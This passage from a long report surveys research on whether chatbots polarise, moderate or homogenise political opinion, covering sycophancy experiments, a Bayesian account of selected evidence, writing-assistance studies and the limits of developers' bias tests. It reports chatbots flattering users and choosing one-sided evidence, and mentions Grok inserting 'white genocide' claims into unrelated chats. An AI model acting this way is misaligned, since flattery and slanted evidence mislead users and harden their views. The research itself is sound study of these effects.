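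An open setting would remove the secrecy, but it could well produce more slant. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one sentence identifying the user as a conservative Republican moved all six models from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers, whereas memory in the Princeton audit moved answers by less than a tenth of a point. Someone who picks a conservative chatbot at least knows that its answers are conservative, and can switch the setting off to see what changes. Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, told La Banca that users can also ask for a neutral analysis with arguments on both sides. This is sensible advice, but people who think their chatbot's answers are already neutral are unlikely to follow it.

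## Agreeable chatbots and stronger opinions

A chatbot that agrees with its users could polarise them by turning mild opinions into firm ones. Experiments show that chatbots can strengthen opinions when researchers tell them to agree with the user, but the evidence that ordinary chatbots do so is much weaker.

### What counts as sycophancy

Agreement is sycophantic only when it is unwarranted. A chatbot that agrees that 17 × 3 is 51 isn't being sycophantic, because the user is right, and neither is one that politely tells a user they made a mistake.

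Counts of sycophancy can blur this distinction. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study that found sycophancy in 58% of its tests of older models on maths and medicine, but that figure includes cases in which the chatbot gave way to a user who was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

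Many political questions have no correct answer to check a chatbot's replies against. Researchers can instead put opposite suggestions to the same chatbot. If it agrees with one user that films are getting longer and with another that they are getting shorter, at least one of them is getting unwarranted agreement. Researchers can also check whether a chatbot raises an argument more often with users whose views the argument supports.

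Sometimes a chatbot validates the person while rejecting what they say. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the chatbot might reply that they did what was right for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "social sycophancy".

### How training can produce it

Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers rewards agreement if people prefer it. If they choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 times in 100, the training will favour agreement a little, even if no developer wanted that. A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that sycophancy was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments".

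Ratings may not be the only cause of agreeable answers. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. Models also learn to produce likely continuations of a text, so they may favour examples that fit what the user has already said. Better ratings alone might not fix either problem.

People seem to like agreement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. But there may be a limit to how much they want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a version told to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy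 over time.

### How selected evidence can mislead a careful reasoner

Flattery could be expected to harden the opinions of people who believe what suits them, but Batista and Griffiths show that a sycophantic chatbot could also mislead someone without this bias. Their hypothetical user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

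Suppose that crime fell in 70% of the towns that tried a policing policy if the policy works, but in only 30% if it fails. In fact it fails. Someone who thinks both possibilities are equally likely asks a chatbot for ten examples. A fair sample would typically contain three towns where crime fell and seven where it didn't, which would make this person about 97% sure that the policy fails.

Now suppose the user mentions a hunch that the policy works, and the chatbot chooses examples to match. It accurately describes seven towns where crime fell and three where it didn't, but together the examples give a false picture. Each town where crime fell multiplies the user's odds that the policy works by 7/3, and each of the others divides them by 7/3. Overall, the odds rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so a user starting from even odds ends up about 97% sure that the policy works.

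If 1,000 equally undecided people consult this chatbot, and 500 mention a hunch that the policy works while 500 mention a hunch that it fails, each person will become 97% sure of their hunch. The average belief stays the same, but the population splits into two confident groups with opposite views. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people suggest each hypothesis as often as their existing evidence supports it, talking to a sycophantic chatbot leaves the population's average belief unchanged but makes individuals surer of whatever they suggested.

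The argument depends on users not knowing how the chatbot chooses its examples. A user who knew the chatbot would find seven supporting towns for either hunch would learn nothing from them and remain undecided. But United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model in which even an ideally rational user can spiral into delusion. Each time the chatbot validates an idea, the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also validates.

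### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people, using a puzzle that psychologists have studied since 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is easy to guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

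| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users were about one-fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random sequences, yet they became more confident. A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise their thinking but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of sequences did more harm than the flattery.

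The puzzle took about five minutes, and the participants had no stake in the answer. People may resist new evidence more when it concerns a political belief they have held for years. Also, 16% of participants who saw random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But the difference in confidence between these groups was more than 60 points, too large for the dropouts to explain.

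### Effects on political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on how agreeable chatbots affect political opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version that questioned them, and a third with a version given no special instructions. The control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

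The agreeable chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer. The disagreeable one made opinions 2.28 points less extreme and reduced certainty. Suppose supporters of gun control start at 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 and opponents start at 25. If the agreeable chatbot moved everyone 2.68 points further from the middle, the gap between the groups would widen from 50 points to about 55. The disagreeable one would narrow it to about 45.

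GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on how extreme people's opinions were, which surprised the researchers. With only about 270 people in each group, they could have missed a small effect. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of what a chatbot can do when told to agree than of how ordinary conversations with ChatGPT affected people's opinions.

The third experiment separated validation from facts. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the theory that opinions become more extreme mostly because of selected evidence.

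Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This makes users less likely to discount one-sided evidence that favours their own view.

Making chatbots disagree may not help everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them by appealing to political values. Participants with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views appeared to become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers based this finding on their reading of the conversations and call it exploratory.

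### Effects on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects, but on people's views of their own quarrels rather than on political opinions. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test, like Jain and colleagues', used Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Because readers had ruled against every poster in the sample, any adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would have looked sycophantic, though other human judges gave similar results.

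The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who used a critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were even larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts, and were about the same whether the advice had a warm or neutral tone and whether people believed it came from a human or an AI.

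It isn't clear how much of the difference was due to sycophancy. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which could make people doubt themselves even when they had behaved well. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

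### What happens with repeated use

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth used no chatbot. To make the neutral version, the researchers used a second AI step to remove any validating language from its replies.

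People who used the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks either. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral conversation did. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism lowering people's confidence.

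In the trial, users of the agreeable chatbot were 0.2 SD less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one, although they spent as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In another experiment, people who had just used an agreeable chatbot felt less need to discuss the same problem with anyone else.

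The trial covered matters such as relationships and daily habits, and people who stop asking friends for advice on these may still argue with them about politics. If they also discussed politics with friends less, they might hear fewer objections from those who disagree with them.

### Whether personalisation adds much

A chatbot can be sycophantic without a profile of the user. Someone who asks why gun control is a bad idea has already revealed which answer they want. Memory might make a chatbot more agreeable, as it did for several models in experiments by Jain and colleagues. But the evidence that personalisation greatly increases chatbots' influence is weak.

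*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

People in all three groups felt closer to their chatbot as the days passed, and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to these changes. On the first day, it made people less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 SD. This happened even in the group whose chatbot used earlier conversations, although there were none yet. That chatbot already had instructions to personalise its replies, and these may have put people off.

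The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation for several outcomes. Their evidence about personalisation is stronger than their evidence about exposure, because they randomly assigned only personalisation. Everyone used a chatbot for all five days, so some of the changes over time could be due to the daily change of topic or to growing familiarity with the survey. The trial also measured people's relationship with the chatbot and their attitudes to advice, not their political opinions. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a chatbot that is both personalised and sycophantic could have larger effects.

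A 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well chatbots could change political opinions. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background or initial opinion had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. However, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or ideology were more persuasive than general ones. Studies of persuasion are only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's view instead of trying to change it.

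### Sycophantic advice that narrows disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the idea that sycophancy polarises people. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how to invest money, how much to give to another person and whether to support a public policy. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then consulted an ordinary chatbot, consulted a more sycophantic one or decided without AI.

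The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving about eight arguments for the user's leaning for every five against it. Yet compared with no chatbot, it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would move people's choices further apart.

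The proposed explanation is that users learned something from the chatbot while allowing for its tendency to agree with them. Opinions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, which would make sense if experience teaches people to discount flattery. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

This experiment is better evidence about ordinary chatbots than experiments that compare two specially instructed ones, because its control group made decisions without AI. But most people don't have a strong prior opinion about how to divide money in an experiment, and few would lose friends by changing their mind about it, so the result may not apply to committed partisans discussing abortion.

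### From firmer opinions to polarisation

Firmer opinions on both sides would increase issue polarisation, but would not necessarily make people dislike their opponents more. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested how chatbots affect that dislike. Their 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

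A chatbot that played a member of the opposing party and agreed with participants reduced their affective polarisation by 5.3 points, compared with one that played a member of their own party and agreed. Affective polarisation initially averaged 47.5 points. A chatbot that played a member of their own party but disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points in the same comparison. The effect of agreement therefore depends on which party the chatbot seems to belong to. None of the versions significantly changed how extreme participants' own positions were. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether agreement from one's own side increases hostility.

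At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared. The changes that Rathje and colleagues measured after one short conversation could fade too. Repeated conversations might renew them, but there was no sign in the three-week trial that certainty builds up, at least on personal matters.

The number of users also limits the effect on a population. Pew found that 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information. If an agreeable chatbot made their opinions 2.68 points more extreme, the average increase across all adults would be about 0.2 points. Wider use would raise this figure, as would any influence users had on their friends.

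All these results about opinions come from what people told researchers. Someone who has just read several arguments for their own side may choose 78 on a scale instead of 75 without changing how they vote or treat opponents.

Outside an experiment, people can choose the chatbot that agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Experiments that assign chatbots at random will understate the agreeable chatbot's effect on its actual users if the people who choose it are the most easily influenced, and overstate it if they already hold extreme views and have little room to become more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people were keener to consult AI on the decisions where it did least to narrow disagreement, but their participants chose whether to use a chatbot for a particular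 task, not which chatbot to use for years.

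## Chatbots that draw everyone towards the same views

Chatbots could also make people's views more alike, which is the opposite of polarisation. More than a billion people use language models (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026), and most of the popular models come from a handful of companies. If those models give everybody similar answers, people who used to disagree may come to hold the same opinions, or to defend them with the same few arguments.

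Homogenisation is a loss of variety in what a population thinks or writes, caused by many people using the same or similar systems. It is easy to confuse with depolarisation (opposing sides moving closer together or disliking each other less), persuasion in one political direction, and convergence on the truth.

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and residents rate from 0 to 10 how sure they are that this will reduce traffic. Motorists average 4 and cyclists average 9. A year later, after many residents have asked chatbots about the plan, motorists average 7 and cyclists still average 9, so the gap has fallen from 5 points to 2.

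All four descriptions fit these numbers. The motorists may have picked up the chatbots' stock answer. The two sides have moved closer together. The chatbots may favour the charge, and have moved only the motorists because the cyclists' support could not rise much further. Or the charge may work, and the motorists have learned this. Several of these can be true at once, so a researcher would need more evidence to tell which are.

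| Possible change | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Chatbot users give fewer different reasons for their views than before, while non-users' reasons stay varied |
| Depolarisation | The groups also move closer on questions where neither starts near the end of the scale |
| Persuasion in one direction | Chatbots raise confidence in such charges whether or not the evidence supports them |
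| Convergence on the truth | Traffic falls once the charge begins, and chatbots lower people's confidence in schemes that failed |

A chatbot can reduce polarisation without making people's views more alike. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a chatbot that played a friendly member of the other party reduced hostility without making people's own positions significantly less extreme. Arguments can also become more uniform while people remain just as divided, as would happen if every motorist repeated one argument against the charge and every cyclist repeated one argument for it.

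### How similar the models are

In 2025, Jiang and co-authors gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, and they called the models an "Artificial Hivemind".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a similar test on 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers about time, and there were many rare metaphors, including pickpockets and glaciers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

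Their more important objection is that the original paper had no human answers for comparison, and plenty of people would also compare time to a river. The original paper counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed this threshold, because answers to the same prompt tend to share words and format. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this overlap doesn't explain all of the similarity. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that users and developers could reduce the problem without retraining the models.

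### The Financial Times analysis

In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media had moved power away from experts, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Later that month the Financial Times published John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which tested this idea using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

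Burn-Murdoch found that all the chatbots tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. On average, hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

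Language models simulated the users in these conversations, and half of the simulated users were given views based on the survey data, according to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing for UnHerd (2026). The survey answers came from real people, but nobody observed a real person talking to a chatbot or changing their mind. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of their original position plus 20% of the chatbot's.

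If a user starts at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the chatbot's answer is at 60, the user's new opinion is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84. With this formula, any answer less extreme than the user's opinion has a moderating effect. The analysis therefore provides evidence about where chatbots' answers lie, but not about how far people move. It also can't detect whether chatbots might polarise people by agreeing with them. The formula would leave this user at 90 if the chatbot agreed exactly, whereas in experiments with real people, agreeable chatbots have made opinions more extreme.

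Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, raise a different objection, which is that the studies in which chatbots corrected false beliefs used chatbots designed to challenge people. They expect companies that earn money from advertising to build chatbots that flatter users. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel worry about a less direct influence, through design decisions that keep people using the product for longer. Their prediction is about future chatbots, but in the experiment on everyday decisions described earlier, an ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic and still brought people's choices closer together.

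### How far real people move

According to UnHerd, the 20% weight was based on a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. A field experiment suggests that this weight is much too high for ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly gave some participants a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot argued only in passing, when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

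This tests convergence quite directly, because the chatbot pushed supporters and opponents towards each other. After eight weeks, participants' views had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used a normal chatbot over the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. Someone at 4 on the scale who moved 20% of the way towards a chatbot arguing for 1 would move 0.6 points. A 20% weight is therefore plausible for a determined attempt at persuasion, but not for passing remarks.

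The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's service, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

A slant matters more when people discuss the subject at length. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or favourable to it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A shared slant might therefore have little effect on most users but more on those who regularly ask about politics.

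### What AI help does to people's writing

People who never ask a chatbot about politics may still use one to write. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

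The AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100, and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures. For example, writers who had sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3. A population's writing can therefore become both more uniform and more extreme in tone, so uniform writing is not a sign of depolarisation.

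Writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases and edited it in only 23%. Warning them about the distortion made no reliable difference. Röttger and colleagues also had software generate several versions and choose the one closest to the writer's own position. This roughly halved the added extremity, but writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that fixed the problem might therefore lose users.

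Abdulhai and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use a language model. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had the model write much of their text than among people without access. This increase is relative, so if 20% of essays had been neutral without AI, about 34% would have been neutral with heavy use. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

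Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay. The study also classified the arguments in the essays rather than the participants' beliefs afterwards.

The two results may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the models a writer's opinion to express, and the resulting text stated it more strongly. In the essay experiment, heavy users could leave the choice of argument to the model, which may have tended to present both sides.

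*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) offers a similar explanation for changes in computer code. The study compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online contests between 2019 and 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the code became more alike, but the methods for solving the problems did not. Many programs include a "seed", an arbitrary starting number for generating random values. Among those in the study that did, the share using 42, a joke from a comic novel, rose from about 42% when ChatGPT was released to 92% in May 2026.

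Burtch suggests that the choices people leave to the model converge, while those they make themselves stay varied. If this holds in politics, someone who asks for a speech against a tax keeps their own opinion but may get the same arguments as everyone else who asks. Someone who asks which side to take leaves the opinion to the model too. But the contests rewarded people for finding better methods than their rivals, and few people have a similar incentive to hold original political opinions.

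Earlier research also found more convergence in style than in substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which writing became more uniform while its core content stayed the same. But writing with AI can change opinions too. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that made slanted autocomplete suggestions. The attitudes they reported afterwards had moved towards the assistant's position.

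### Common defaults or personal models

Training a chatbot on many people's combined preferences gives everyone the same defaults. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that this serves minorities badly. If 60% of the people who rate answers prefer direct ones and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the training favours directness for everybody.

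Shared defaults also give a few companies influence over a great many people. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A slight change of emphasis would not be as easy to notice.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that many decision-makers can do worse collectively by relying on the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each of them. For example, suppose 101 people vote on a question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow a model that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Real voters' errors are not independent, so the true loss would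 be smaller.

Personalisation can preserve variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show this in a mathematical model of writing style. Suppose one writer prefers to use "I" in 40% of sentences and another in 20%, while a shared AI uses it in 10%. If both give equal weight to their own preference and the AI's style, they end up at 25% and 15%, which halves the difference between them. If each instead has an AI that learns only from their own writing, both eventually return to their preferred style.

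In the same model, authors may conform more than is good for the group, because each gains from writing in a clear, familiar style but ignores how much others value variety. The model covers only style, and personalisation poses the opposite risk for opinions. If chatbots adapt their account of the facts to each user, people may have too little in common to argue productively, and groups may drift apart, as in the earlier two-group example.

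Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization" to avoid both dangers. Tone, length and level of detail would vary freely between users. Answers on subjects that involve people's values could vary too, but only with safeguards such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy and safety rules would be the same for everyone. The system would also have to show a variety of viewpoints, even to users who tended to prefer one side.

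Supporters of common defaults can object that nobody could properly audit billions of different versions of a chatbot. Gârbacea answers that the fixed rules would still apply to every version, so auditors could check those rules. This works less well for slant than for false statements, because the proposal treats emphasis as generally suitable for personalisation, and the two slanted answers about tariffs described earlier differed only in emphasis.

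People who want more personalisation can object that the limits return power to the developer, because somebody has to decide which claims count as facts and which viewpoints a user ought to see. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through an open process that people could challenge, and adds that many users don't want to be in a filter bubble, so a good system would learn this preference too. Some users probably do feel that way, but in the news experiment described earlier, giving people control over their recommendations did not lead them to choose a broader mix.

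The paper's evidence that shared models suppress opinions is also weaker than it seems. The paper attributes the rise in neutral essays to "prolonged model exposure", but each participant in that experiment wrote only one essay.

### When chatbots would unite or divide people

The 80/20 formula is too simple to predict real changes in opinion, but it helps show what the outcome depends on. Suppose left-wing users average 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, right-wing users average 80, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the answers they get.

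| Answers that each side gets | Left-wing users | Right-wing users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Both sides get answers at 50 | 26 | 74 | 48 |
| The left gets 40, the right gets 60 | 24 | 76 | 52 |
| The left gets 10, the right gets 90 | 18 | 82 | 64 |

The gap between users' views shrinks as long as the chatbot's answers to them are closer together than their views are. A little personalisation therefore weakens the pull towards the middle without reversing it. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory shifted its answers by far too little to match the distance between committed partisans. With memory off, there is even less reason to expect users to get different answers, unless they reveal their politics in the question. Memory could still divide people in a way the formula leaves out, if the chatbot uses it to select evidence that makes them surer of what they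 already believe.

Chatbots are most likely to draw people towards the same view on factual questions with a well-supported answer. ChatGPT, for example, answered a question about vaccines the same way for almost every invented user. This convergence is mostly a benefit, provided the answer is right. Questions of value, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, have no agreed answer. A chatbot that gave everyone the same default answer to them would spread one set of priorities, while one that personalised its answers could reinforce each user's own.

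Much also depends on whether one chatbot dominates or people choose among several by political taste. Rival chatbots with moderate leanings, like those in the Financial Times analysis, could still draw hardliners towards the centre, but they could also divide people who start there. If two people at 50 choose chatbots whose answers are at 40 and 60, the formula moves them to 48 and 52. With enough users like them, the extremes would shrink while the centre split into two moderate groups. If companies instead competed for partisans by offering chatbots more extreme than their users, as in the last row of the table, the whole population would move apart.

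## Why tests of single interactions miss these effects

AI companies test their chatbots for political bias, sycophancy and harmful content. The tests they publish are mostly individual-level evaluations, which judge a system by single responses or conversations. A chatbot can do well on these and still change opinion across a population. Tests miss some effects because they leave out something a better test would include, such as what the chatbot remembers about its users. Other effects depend on how people respond to the chatbot and to one another, so no test of the chatbot alone can measure them.

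### What developers test now

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides. One request in a pair might ask for arguments in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other for arguments in favour of the Republicans'. The pairs cover 150 topics and tasks that range from formal essays to funny stories. An AI model grades the two responses together, and the pair scores badly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points. The grader also records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to help.

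In that report, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All six are now old models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces the release of newer models.

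The political bias test described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most heated conservative version says the country is being invaded. An AI grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason.

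OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on heated ones. Heated liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, still refers to this test and gives no newer scores.

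Gemini's 97% comes from a test by Anthropic, not Google. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, named many tests without giving the results.

Tests of sycophancy usually add pressure to a question and check whether the answer changes. The user might state an opinion first, reply "are you sure?" to a correct answer, or claim to have written the essay the model is judging. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran several published tests of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. With no special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test. In another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, and its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6%.

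To test how a model handles harmful content, testers send it requests it should refuse and harmless requests on similar subjects that it should answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 of each about elections, in which two Claude models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations that real users have had with its models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

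Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention chatbot memory in their accounts of their political bias tests. Anthropic tested its model both alone and with the system prompt from its claude.ai website (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation). OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT responses, which is closer to ordinary use, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. It did not give separate figures for users with different politics.

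OpenAI acknowledges that this percentage is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

### Leans too small to fail

Suppose a grader scores each answer from −3 (favours the left) to +3 (favours the right) and fails any answer more than 1 point from the centre. A chatbot whose answers all lean 0.1 points to the left would pass every time. This test catches only large errors, but a small lean shared by millions of answers matters more than an occasional large error because its effects accumulate.

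A pass rate also doesn't show the direction of the failures. If Mythos 5.1's score is the share of pairs that passed, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The score would be the same whether all 23 favoured the left or were split evenly between left and right.

Small differences between scores may also depend on the grader. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as graders, they agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models that lean the same way could agree and both miss the lean. This is plausible because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies lean in similar directions when they edit posts.

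A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits posts, so a chatbot might give a balanced answer about gun control and still make its users' posts slightly more favourable to gun control when it edits them.

### Averages that cancel out

A test can detect small political leans in individual answers but hide them when it combines the results. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are left-wing and half are right-wing, and a grader gives right-leaning answers positive scores and left-leaning answers negative scores. The table shows three chatbots whose answers are all 0.1 points from the centre.

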